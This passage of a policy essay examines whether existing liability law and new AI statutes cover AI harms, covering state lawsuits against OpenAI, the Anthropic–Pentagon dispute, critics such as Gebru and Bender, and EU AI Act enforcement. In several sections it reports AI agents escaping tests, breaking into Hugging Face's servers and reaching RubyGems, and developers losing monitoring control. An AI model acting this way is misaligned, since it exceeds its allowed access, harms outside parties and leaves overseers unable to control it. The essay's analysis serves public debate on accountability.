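The claim that existing law suffices has a practical test, which is whether injured people can use it. Liability law offers three main routes.

Negligence is carelessness that causes harm. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand expressed the standard as a formula. A defendant is careless if they skipped a precaution that would have cost less than *P* × *L*, where *P* is the probability of the accident and *L* is the loss. A developer that won't spend $5 billion to avoid an expected loss of $10 billion is therefore negligent. Courts can reach the right verdict here under existing law, without a rule that mentions AI. But it is hard to prove *P* when the evidence is on the developer's servers, and to collect damages afterwards.

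Under strict product liability, a victim has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. Consumer-protection law targets companies that mislead their customers, and in the United States a state attorney general can usually bring a case without waiting for a victim to sue.

| Claim | What the claimant must show | Where AI makes it hard |
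|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company owed a duty of care, broke it and so caused the harm | Nobody has settled what a careful developer does, and a user's own decisions come between the chatbot and the injury |
| Product liability | A defective product caused the harm | A court may doubt that software is a product, and a chatbot can answer the same question well one day and badly the next |
| Consumer protection | The company misled consumers or treated them unfairly | A promise of "safety" can be too vague to be false |

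Florida's June 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI cites fairly specific promises. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, the company ran LinkedIn advertisements telling parents that ChatGPT came with "always-on teen safety protections". The state also pleads negligence and strict liability. By September the case had reached a dispute over which court should hear it, and a federal judge sent it back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

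### The states against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed coordinated suits against OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the suits share large identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe, especially to parents, when they were harmful. They also allege that ChatGPT assisted with suicide and violence, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions, and that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. The suits also cite the Hugging Face attack, and Iowa's includes a separate count about testing autonomous agents.

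OpenAI responded to the states' lawsuit by saying that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the allegations may concern events before August, when the company introduced a more protective version for teenagers, though the states doubt that this version is any safer.

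Texas followed on 23 October with claims under two statutes, one on deceptive trade practices and one on children's online safety. IBTimes UK's *Texas AG Accuses OpenAI of Failing to Protect Children* reports that the state wants to bar minors from ChatGPT, hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable, and collect up to $10,000 per violation. If a court counted a million misled Texans as a million violations, the penalties could total $10 billion.

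No court had ruled on the eight states' claims or on Texas's by 24 November, according to *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin. California sued on 16 November, and Oregon sued the next day for at least $2.035 billion on five claims, including negligence, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026).

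These suits give defenders of existing law some real evidence. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) observe in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* that the eight states didn't wait for federal AI rules. Consumer-protection laws can also carry large penalties. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin report that in October a New Mexico court imposed penalties of $25 billion on Meta after a jury found that Facebook had deceived people about privacy and other practices. Meta says it will appeal. In August, Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over harm to teenagers on Facebook and Instagram.

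But OpenAI disputes that existing law covers some of the most serious harm. Families and survivors of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University sued the company over ChatGPT's alleged role. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that on 25 November OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss their suits, arguing that established law doesn't recognise such claims. If the court agrees, existing law will have a gap that its defenders say doesn't exist. A ruling against OpenAI would make the argument that existing law is enough much stronger.

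The remedies the states seek also complicate the idea that old law is the lighter option. Texas wants a court-approved evaluator to check every new OpenAI model before its release to Texans. Arkansas wants limits on advanced testing and on self-improving models until more safeguards exist, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*. If the states succeed, judges would be writing rules much like those Amodei wants from Congress, but the rules would bind only OpenAI. OpenAI itself objects to this. In a statement quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*, it asked for policies that apply to the whole industry, "not just one company".

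### Europe amends its liability law

European lawmakers have already decided that the old liability rules need changes. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. The victim still has to prove a defect, an injury and the link between them, but a court can order the company to hand over evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. A court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely.

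The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. It doesn't cover discrimination, so a job applicant rejected by biased software can't use it to claim compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate law to make negligence claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

England and Wales may do the same. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, opened a consultation on the Consumer Protection Act 1987. According to a summary by Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, its proposals would treat software and AI systems as products however companies supply them, and clarify who is liable for defects that appear later, for example after an update. In exceptionally hard cases, a court could presume a defect unless the company disproved it. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, so a statute is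 some way off.

Both reforms are new binding rules, which counts against the claim that the old rules were enough. They do support the milder claim that lawmakers can repair liability law without setting up an AI regulator.

### When the wrongdoer is an AI agent

The Cato Institute opposes heavy regulation, but it concedes that there is a large gap in liability law. Under vicarious liability, an employer normally has to pay when an employee harms someone in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face's servers to complete a work task, Hugging Face could probably have claimed against OpenAI under this rule. But an AI agent did it, and Cato says vicarious liability doesn't apply to AI agents.

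The victim can still argue that the company itself was negligent, for instance in how it isolated its tests, but would then have to find out how the tests worked. Product liability and consumer law are even less promising. OpenAI hadn't sold the agents to anyone, so it is hard to call them a defective product, and the EU directive compensates only individuals, which rules out a company like Hugging Face. Consumer law protects people who relied on a company's statements, but a stranger whose server the agents broke into may never have read any.

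California is now trying another approach by suing OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, argues that the company's development of unsafe agents is a public nuisance, a legal category for conduct that endangers or obstructs the public at large. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

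Bonta's office says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents at least 80 times during testing. It also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. No court has tested these claims. If they are true, even a state government that can demand documents has struggled to learn what happened, and a private victim would struggle more.

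Cato suggests that Congress settle how liability law applies to AI agents, particularly those still in development, so that companies bear the costs of the agents' misbehaviour. It also mentions a possible statutory duty of care for AI development. Either would be a fairly modest new binding rule.

### The government and Anthropic

Cato worries most about a different kind of law, one that lets officials shut down a model. Such a power might stop a catastrophe, but it would also let a government punish a company it dislikes or censor one whose models produce unwelcome content, since the same model can help plan a cyberattack or run a political campaign. Cato points to the US government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026.

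In July 2025 Anthropic and three other companies signed contracts with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million each. The Pentagon later wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's model, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic asked for two exceptions, one for mass surveillance of Americans and one for fully autonomous weapons, for which it considered current models too unreliable. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced that the Pentagon would label the company a supply-chain risk. According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, the Commerce Department reportedly put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in June and lifted them after 18 days.

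Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the label lets the government stop its contractors and their suppliers from using Anthropic's products. Hegseth had used two statutes, so Anthropic challenged him in two courts. Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California ruled that the label under one statute was unlawful retaliation against the company for speaking out, and that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the label under the other statute by two votes to one.

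The government's case isn't frivolous, because people could die if a model stopped cooperating during a military operation. The appeals court saw evidence that Claude would not answer some questions from researchers at one agency. Anthropic had also objected that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court held that the government's concern was reasonable and that the statute doesn't require the company to have hostile intent.

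However, 17 former national security officials from administrations of both parties told the court in October that the decision was made before the reasons for it. Hegseth signed the formal determination four days after announcing it. The officials also warned that no company can promise to develop AI safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" gets it blacklisted, as MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports. Varona's (2026) *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider. Its challenge was still pending in mid-November.

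The episode supports Cato's fear of arbitrary power, but it is weak evidence against AI legislation. The government used existing procurement and export laws, which gave it those powers without any AI legislation. A statute that set out when officials may and may not act against a model could have limited their discretion. Cato more or less agrees, since it asks Congress for a rules-based system that would restrain the executive.

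State officials also have wide discretion under existing law. When Texas sued OpenAI, the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, was running for the US Senate with help from Elon Musk, who competes with the company (Klibanoff, 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*). The suit may be sound, but avoiding new AI rules doesn't prevent selective enforcement.

### Limits on a shutdown power

The Cato Institute proposes three main safeguards for any law that lets the government stop a model:

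- The law should define catastrophic risk as clearly as possible. Cato points to a draft bill by Anthropic, with a threshold of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage.
- A judge should approve any shutdown, quickly if the danger is imminent.
- The government should have to prove its case, so that a developer never has to prove that its model is harmless.

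Cato also wants the law to name a single responsible agency. These limits are sensible, but two are harder to write than they seem.

The threshold is measured in deaths and dollars, which are clear enough after a disaster, but beforehand the government has only a probability. Suppose evaluators think that a model has a 2% chance of helping someone kill 10,000 people. The expected toll is 200 deaths, four times the number in the draft. A government that had to prove that the deaths were more likely than not would still lose, because there is a 98% chance that nobody dies. The law would have to define what level of risk is unacceptable, and lawyers would then argue about the 2% estimate, which is the sort of grey area that Cato wants to avoid.

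The strength of judicial review depends on how closely judges are willing to examine a decision. An appeals court heard Anthropic's case, but the judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Under that standard, a court could uphold a shutdown order on thin evidence. A new law would have to require judges to weigh the evidence themselves.

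Putting the burden of proof on the government also has a drawback, because the developer holds most of the evidence about its model. The government can't meet that burden without access to the company's internal information, so Cato's safeguard works best alongside the audits and reporting duties that many opponents of regulation dislike.

### Capture, delay and rivals

Regulatory capture happens when an industry's biggest companies shape the rules to suit themselves, and it doesn't require bribery. If complying with a law costs $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $20 million spends half. A large company can therefore sincerely support strict rules and still benefit from them. This is a reason to be suspicious when Anthropic drafts a bill or OpenAI calls for rules that cover the entire industry.

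The usual remedy for regulatory capture is to apply the heaviest duties only to developers above a certain size. This protects start-ups only as long as legislators don't lower the threshold. It also exempts small companies with dangerous models, so lawmakers have to accept either some capture or some danger from those companies.

The harm Thierer stresses most is delay, which occurs whenever a rule keeps a useful product from the people who need it. The size of that harm depends on the rule and has to be measured. A duty to report accidents hardly delays anything, but a requirement to prove a model harmless could delay its release forever. Most of Thierer's examples resemble the proof requirement, so they are weak evidence against rules like accident reporting.

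He also argues that most countries will refuse to restrain themselves, because any country that does will fall behind its rivals. He thinks worldwide controls could create dangers of their own, including mass surveillance and conflict between states. The fear of conflict is plausible. He cites a 2023 article in *Time* in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, who campaigns for a global shutdown of AI development, suggested air strikes on data centres.

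Supporters of binding rules can reply that few such rules would slow developers much. An audit takes a developer some weeks, which helps a rival only if the race is very close. Supporters can also argue that a discretionary decision under existing law, the exclusion of Anthropic, put the American lead at risk. The Pentagon remains interested in Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cybersecurity skills, and the 17 former officials warned that excluding the company could cut the government off from such tools while it competes with China.

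## The case that the harm is already here

Supporters and opponents of new rules argue mostly about what AI might do in the future. A third group thinks this argument is harmful because it draws attention away from people AI is hurting now. Its best-known members are the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who once co-led Google's ethical AI team and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR); the linguist Emily Bender; and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research.

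Within days of the 2023 pause letter, Gebru, Bender and two co-authors published a statement through DAIR (2023) criticizing it for ignoring the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Bender and Hanna list harms to individuals, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through management software.

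Bender and Hanna also compare language models to "enormous Magic 8 Balls" and call machines that go rogue a fantasy. Those claims have aged badly, because OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers in July 2026. But Bender and Hanna's view of what lawmakers should do first doesn't depend on them. Someone who takes extinction seriously can still think the law should start with harms that are already happening, such as wrongful arrests.

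The disagreement is partly about how to compare harms. Gebru recalls that when she asked Elon Musk in 2015 why he worried more about AI than climate change, he replied that only AI could kill every single human. By that reasoning, even a 0.1% chance of extinction outweighs everything on the critics' lists, because 0.1% of eight billion people is an expected eight million deaths. But nobody can measure that probability, whereas a court can establish that the police arrested the wrong man. In its statement, DAIR attributes the focus on hypothetical risks to longtermism, the view that our effects on the far future matter most, and calls that view a dangerous ideology.

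### Who gains from a distant danger

In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, an interview with Duran (2026), Gebru says the warnings carry a coded message that the machine god will bring utopia if "the good guys" control it and the apocalypse if anyone else does. She connects the recent warnings with the stock-market listings that OpenAI and Anthropic were planning and the defence contracts they want. Bender and Hanna make a similar argument in their book *The AI Con*. According to Horgan's summary in *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, they argue that stories of doom cast AI's makers as heroes and imply that AI has extraordinary powers. Horgan himself compares the industry to a protection racket.

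Alarming stories about AI can also be free advertising. In one famous story, GPT-4 persuaded a hired worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. OpenAI reported this in the model's system card, a document describing its training, tests and failures, but did not mention that people had prompted the model and intervened. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) points out that companies publish these cards voluntarily, though they resemble the warnings required on medicines.

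Others ask who gets to set the limits. In NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk*, Sara Hooker, an AI researcher who used to work with Google, says a few large companies want to dictate the pace and expect everyone else to accept it. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the DAIR statement, says the pause letter's narrative benefited supporters of the Future of Life Institute. Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute.

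This is good reason to check what the companies say, but a warning can be true even if the company giving it profits. Gebru's account is also hard to disprove. She told Duran that the companies exaggerated the danger because of their planned listings, and then that they were using the danger as an excuse not to list. Since her account explains both outcomes, neither gives it much support. The advertising explanation also fits the Hugging Face attack poorly, because the victim was an outside company and, if California is right, OpenAI has been reluctant to share details with investigators.

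### How ethics washing works

These critics also doubt the companies' promises. Ethics washing typically starts with a company publishing principles. The engineers who draft them may be sincere, but the principles constrain the company little because it decides what they mean. Its staff then join the panels that write guidelines for the whole industry. When a legislator proposes a binding law, the company cites its principles and the panels' guidelines as evidence that the law is unnecessary.

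The philosopher Thomas Metzinger sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI. In 2019 he wrote in the newspaper *Tagesspiegel* that only four of the group's 52 members were ethicists. He had helped to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. By his account, industry representatives insisted on removing the phrase, and the published guidelines mentioned only "critical concerns". But the EU later passed a law, the AI Act, which bans social scoring, though it doesn't cover military AI.

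The United States has relied more on promises. Bender and Hanna call the commitments that AI companies gave President Biden in 2023 "toothless". In September 2026 executives signed voluntary safety standards with President Trump. Two days later Gebru said that AI companies were lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" to avoid liability under existing laws, and called this regulatory capture (Goodman, 2026, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*).

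However, ethics washing is an attempt to avoid a law, while regulatory capture is an attempt to shape one. Amodei has asked Congress for compulsory audits, so ethics washing describes his conduct poorly, although capture may still be a fair description. Vice President JD Vance voiced a similar suspicion when he said that companies begging for regulation came across as "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*.

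### Google's council and its weapons pledge

In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to improve drone strikes. Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to work on AI for weapons or surveillance, as The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026) reports. The pledge was part of the company's first AI Principles.

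On 26 March 2019 Google announced an outside council to advise it on AI ethics. The council had eight members, including Joanna Bryson and De Kai, and was due to meet four times that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove another member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

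Google's AI ethics council is evidence of how weak such bodies are. It could only give advice, and Google, which had appointed it, could abolish it at will. The council is often cited as an example of ethics washing, but it is weaker evidence of that because it existed for only nine days, so Google had little time to use it as an argument against a law.

MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that Google forced out Gebru, one of its own ethics researchers, in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, a technology central to the company's business.

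Google removed the section on weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles in February 2025. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the new text promises human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, defended the revision in a blog post with a colleague. They argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments should work together on AI that supports national security. Their argument is serious, but the revision shows that the pledge bound Google only as long as Google agreed with it. Google (2026) still says that its AI Principles guide its work, but it can rewrite them.

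In April 2026, with Google close to an agreement on classified work for the Pentagon, hundreds of employees asked the company to refuse all such work. They argued that harmful uses could otherwise occur without Google knowing or being able to stop them. Semafor's *Google staff protest AI-Pentagon deal* (2026) reports that Google had proposed conditions similar to Anthropic's. But Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who tried to stop the deal, writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026) that the contract Google signed has no restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He adds that Hassabis insists the principles haven't changed.

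Turner writes in Transformer, a publication about AI, that DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014 on the condition that nobody would use its technology for military or intelligence purposes. In 2018 DeepMind also pledged not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

Several employees have said publicly that they resigned over the deal, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, followed in October. She objected to Google's existing military contracts with the United States and Israel. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, contrasts her with researchers who quit over fears that AI might turn against humanity.

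| Year | What employees opposed | Google signatories | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Project Maven | Thousands | Google let the contract lapse |
| 2019 | A member of the ethics council | More than 2,000 | Google dissolved the council |
| 2020 | Gebru's dismissal | More than 2,600 | Google didn't reinstate her |
| 2026 | Classified military work | More than 600 | Google signed the deal |

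These protests differed in size and purpose, so the table can't show that staff have lost their influence. But by 2026 companies faced much harsher consequences for refusing the Pentagon, as Anthropic had just experienced. Breaking Google's pledge had never carried any penalty beyond embarrassment and resignations.

### Whether AI ethics is useless

In *The uselessness of AI ethics* (2022), Luke Munn argues that ethical principles for AI are meaningless because people disagree about what they require, isolated because the industry and the training of its workers largely ignore ethics, and toothless because breaking them has no consequences. He also thinks they do damage by taking money and people away from work that could do more good. He would prefer work on wider systems of oppression, along with narrower work on accuracy and auditing.

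Jobin and Mittelstadt had already documented much of the vagueness and lack of enforcement. Munn also claims that effort was wasted, but that depends on what the people writing the guidelines would otherwise have done. They might not have moved to more practical work, such as labour inspection.

Vague words are less of a problem when an institution has to interpret them. Negligence law has relied on "reasonable care" for generations, and courts have worked out what it means case by case. Munn's alternatives need ethical judgement too. If an auditor finds that a face-recognition system misidentifies 1% of one group and 5% of another, someone still has to judge whether the police should use it.

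A written promise also gives people something to hold a company to. Turner could show that Google had abandoned its position on weapons because Google had put that position in writing. Munn could correctly answer that Google signed the deal anyway. Ethics can help decide what a rule should require, but Google's case gives little reason to rely on ethics where there is no rule.

### What these critics want enforced

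In its statement, DAIR asks for "regulation that enforces transparency". Companies would have to make clear when media is synthetic, disclose their training data and model designs, and be accountable for what their products produce. People affected by AI, such as gig workers and artists, would have a say in the rules. Gebru also wants courts to apply existing liability law, which gives her some common ground with opponents of new AI laws.

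Others in this tradition concentrate on decisions about individuals, and want four rights:

- Notice, so that people know software was involved in a decision about them.
- An explanation of how it reached the result.
- An appeal to a human who can change the decision.
- Redress, such as repayment, if the decision was wrong.

Suppose a welfare agency's software wrongly takes €500 from each of 10,000 people (the numbers are invented). If only 1% discover the error and win an appeal, the agency repays €50,000 and keeps €4.95 million. If a right to clear notice and an explanation raises that share to 40%, the agency repays €2 million, but most victims still get nothing, perhaps because they are too ill, busy or afraid of officials to appeal. A regulator therefore also needs the power to order repayment for everyone affected, without waiting for individual appeals.

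Governments would also have to disclose the systems they use. With a public register that described each system and named the official responsible, journalists could look for faults before many people were hurt. This matters because citizens, such as those wrongly accused of owing money under Australia's Robodebt scheme, can't switch to another provider.

Worker protection would cover people managed by software and people who label data for AI companies. Bender and Hanna describe labelling toxic material as repetitive and often traumatic work, done by gig workers and contractors in a global race to the bottom on pay and conditions. Companies that buy labelling can move the work to another country if one raises its standards, so a law would work better if it made them responsible for conditions wherever the work is done. The Global Index on Responsible AI, an international survey, compares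 countries on labour protection and redress, among other things.

### Where present and future harms compete

Many people reject the choice between addressing present harms and addressing future ones. A developer can save money by skipping a test for bias or a test of whether its agents can escape, and outsiders can't easily detect either omission. Independent audits and accident reports could help with both kinds of harm. The eight states' lawsuits against OpenAI already combine the two concerns, citing both harm to children and the attack on Hugging Face.

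The left and AI safety campaigners have also moved closer together. The writer Jasmine Sun says in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that many on the left had long distrusted the campaigners, whom they saw as part of Silicon Valley. By September 2026, public anger about data centres had merged with fear of uncontrolled AI agents, and she credits Bernie Sanders with persuading many on the left that the risk was more than a marketing trick.

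In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 participants across three online experiments. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms. The experiments didn't test whether it distracts legislators and regulators, who have limited time and staff.

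Each member of a regulator's staff can do only one job at a time. If auditing a frontier company takes 20 people one year and auditing a hiring tool takes one person one month, the frontier audit takes as much staff time as 240 hiring audits. A bigger budget would reduce the conflict, but the regulator would still have to decide what to inspect first.

A law can also be limited to catastrophes. Anthropic's draft bill defines catastrophe by deaths, serious injuries and property damage, which would exclude software that unfairly rejected 100,000 job applicants. Legislators could add separate duties on discrimination, but they might instead decide that they had dealt with AI and move on. In Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, Gebru raises the related worry that treating AI mainly as a security matter can remove decisions about it from public debate.

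The remedies sometimes conflict. Licensing a few companies to build the most powerful models might make those models easier to supervise, but it would add to the concentration of power that DAIR complains about. DAIR also wants companies to disclose how they design their models, while people who fear an AI race or a terrorist attack would rather keep some of those details secret. Companies could show the details to a regulator in confidence, but then outside researchers, who are often the ones who find bias, would have to trust the regulator.

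## Which binding laws on AI exist, and what they leave out

Binding rules for AI exist, contrary to the first premise of the claim. The European Union, China, South Korea and several American states have statutes or regulations that explicitly cover AI and penalize violations. But these laws mostly govern products and services that reach the public, so they can miss the conduct that people fear most, such as the attack OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face from inside a test.

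### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the broadest of these laws. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine practices that the Act bans outright, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, scraping the internet to build face-recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, such as "nudification" apps.

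A company that sold software for inferring job applicants' emotions from their faces would break the ban on emotion recognition, which the Commission's guidelines extend to recruitment. The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, except that for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower. An authority could therefore fine a start-up with a turnover of €1 million at most €70,000. If the start-up had earned €200,000 from the banned software, it would still profit after paying the fine, even if inspectors caught every violation, unless they also took the product off the market.

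The Act's next tier, below the bans, covers high-risk uses, such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. Providers of these systems will have to manage risks, check their training data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have EU safety rules. Some organisations will also have to assess how a high-risk system affects people's fundamental rights before they use it, and Uuk reports that this duty also starts on 2 December 2027. Until then, an applicant whom CV-sorting software wrongly rejects has to rely on older discrimination and data-protection law. The EU has thus delayed the part of the Act that would most help the people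 Gebru, Bender and Hanna worry about.

The EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and be built into many products, are the most relevant to fears about humanity's future. Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training a model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the Act presumes that the model carries systemic risk. Its provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties began in August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

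The Commission can fine a provider that breaches these duties up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. If it expects the Commission to catch one breach in ten, the expected fine is at most €60 million. That is enough to deter it from cutting tests to save a few million, but not from rushing out a model when it expects to gain several hundred million by beating a rival. The Commission can also take a model off the European market, which could cost such a company much more than the fine.

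### Four months of enforcement

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the office starts with a request for information, and that a provider risks a fine if its answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model. Tech Policy Press' *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) reports that the office can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

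The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq to 29 August. In one set, the Office asked some of the most advanced developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. Much of the first wave was therefore about copyright and transparency, and had little to do with catastrophes.

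In October the Commission turned to the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The AI Office sent the two companies formal requests because the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report that The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) relayed but did not verify. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, Uuk writes. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission says that on 9 October it had called a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss loss of control, monitoring and recursive self-improvement.

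Neither company had been fined by 4 December. That day, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Four months is too short to judge the Commission's enforcement. Under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined the company two years later. At the same pace, a fine over the summer's incidents would come around the end of 2028. That might still deter other companies, but two years is much longer than the 6 to 12 months in which Amodei fears swarms of agents could become very destructive.

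A smaller case is more worrying because it involved a duty that was easy to check and assigned to a named party. In May, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers. The Act required OpenAI to report this to the Commission, but Tech Policy Press writes that Brussels has admitted the company didn't.

The office is also small. In the first half of 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* later put the total at about 125. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, says this isn't nearly enough. He thinks the office has the legal powers it needs but lacks the people, expertise and political backing to use them.

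The Commission has at least opened other ways to detect breaches. Mätzler reports that it has launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other companies' models. An employee who saw a company fail to submit a required report can now tell the regulator directly.

### Whether the Act reaches a model in testing

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to the summer's incidents. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of a model before the company places it on the market. The New Indian Express reports that Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament argue this leaves Europeans "unprotected" during those phases. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Tech Policy Press that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product goes on sale, and that there is no consensus on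 how the AI Office's powers apply before then.

The Commission rejects the criticism. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, says it can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a provider loses control in a way that affects the EU's internal market. An official gave a narrower version in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official said the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but they start to apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

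The Act's text gives the Commission some support, because the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and nobody intended OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. A court might also find it strange for a law to start applying to a test only because the test went wrong.

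Two other arguments look stronger. First, the Commission told Tech Policy Press that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. On that reading, a company that eventually sells a model is responsible for how it tested the model beforehand. Second, Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* says the agent that attacked Hugging Face ran on two OpenAI models. If either was already on sale in the EU, the exclusion doesn't cover OpenAI's handling of that model.

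If the Commission loses this dispute, a company could keep its most dangerous model in-house and have no obligations for it under the AI Act. Even if the Commission wins, the Act will affect such a model mainly after something has gone wrong, unless the company later sells it.

### California, New York and the other states

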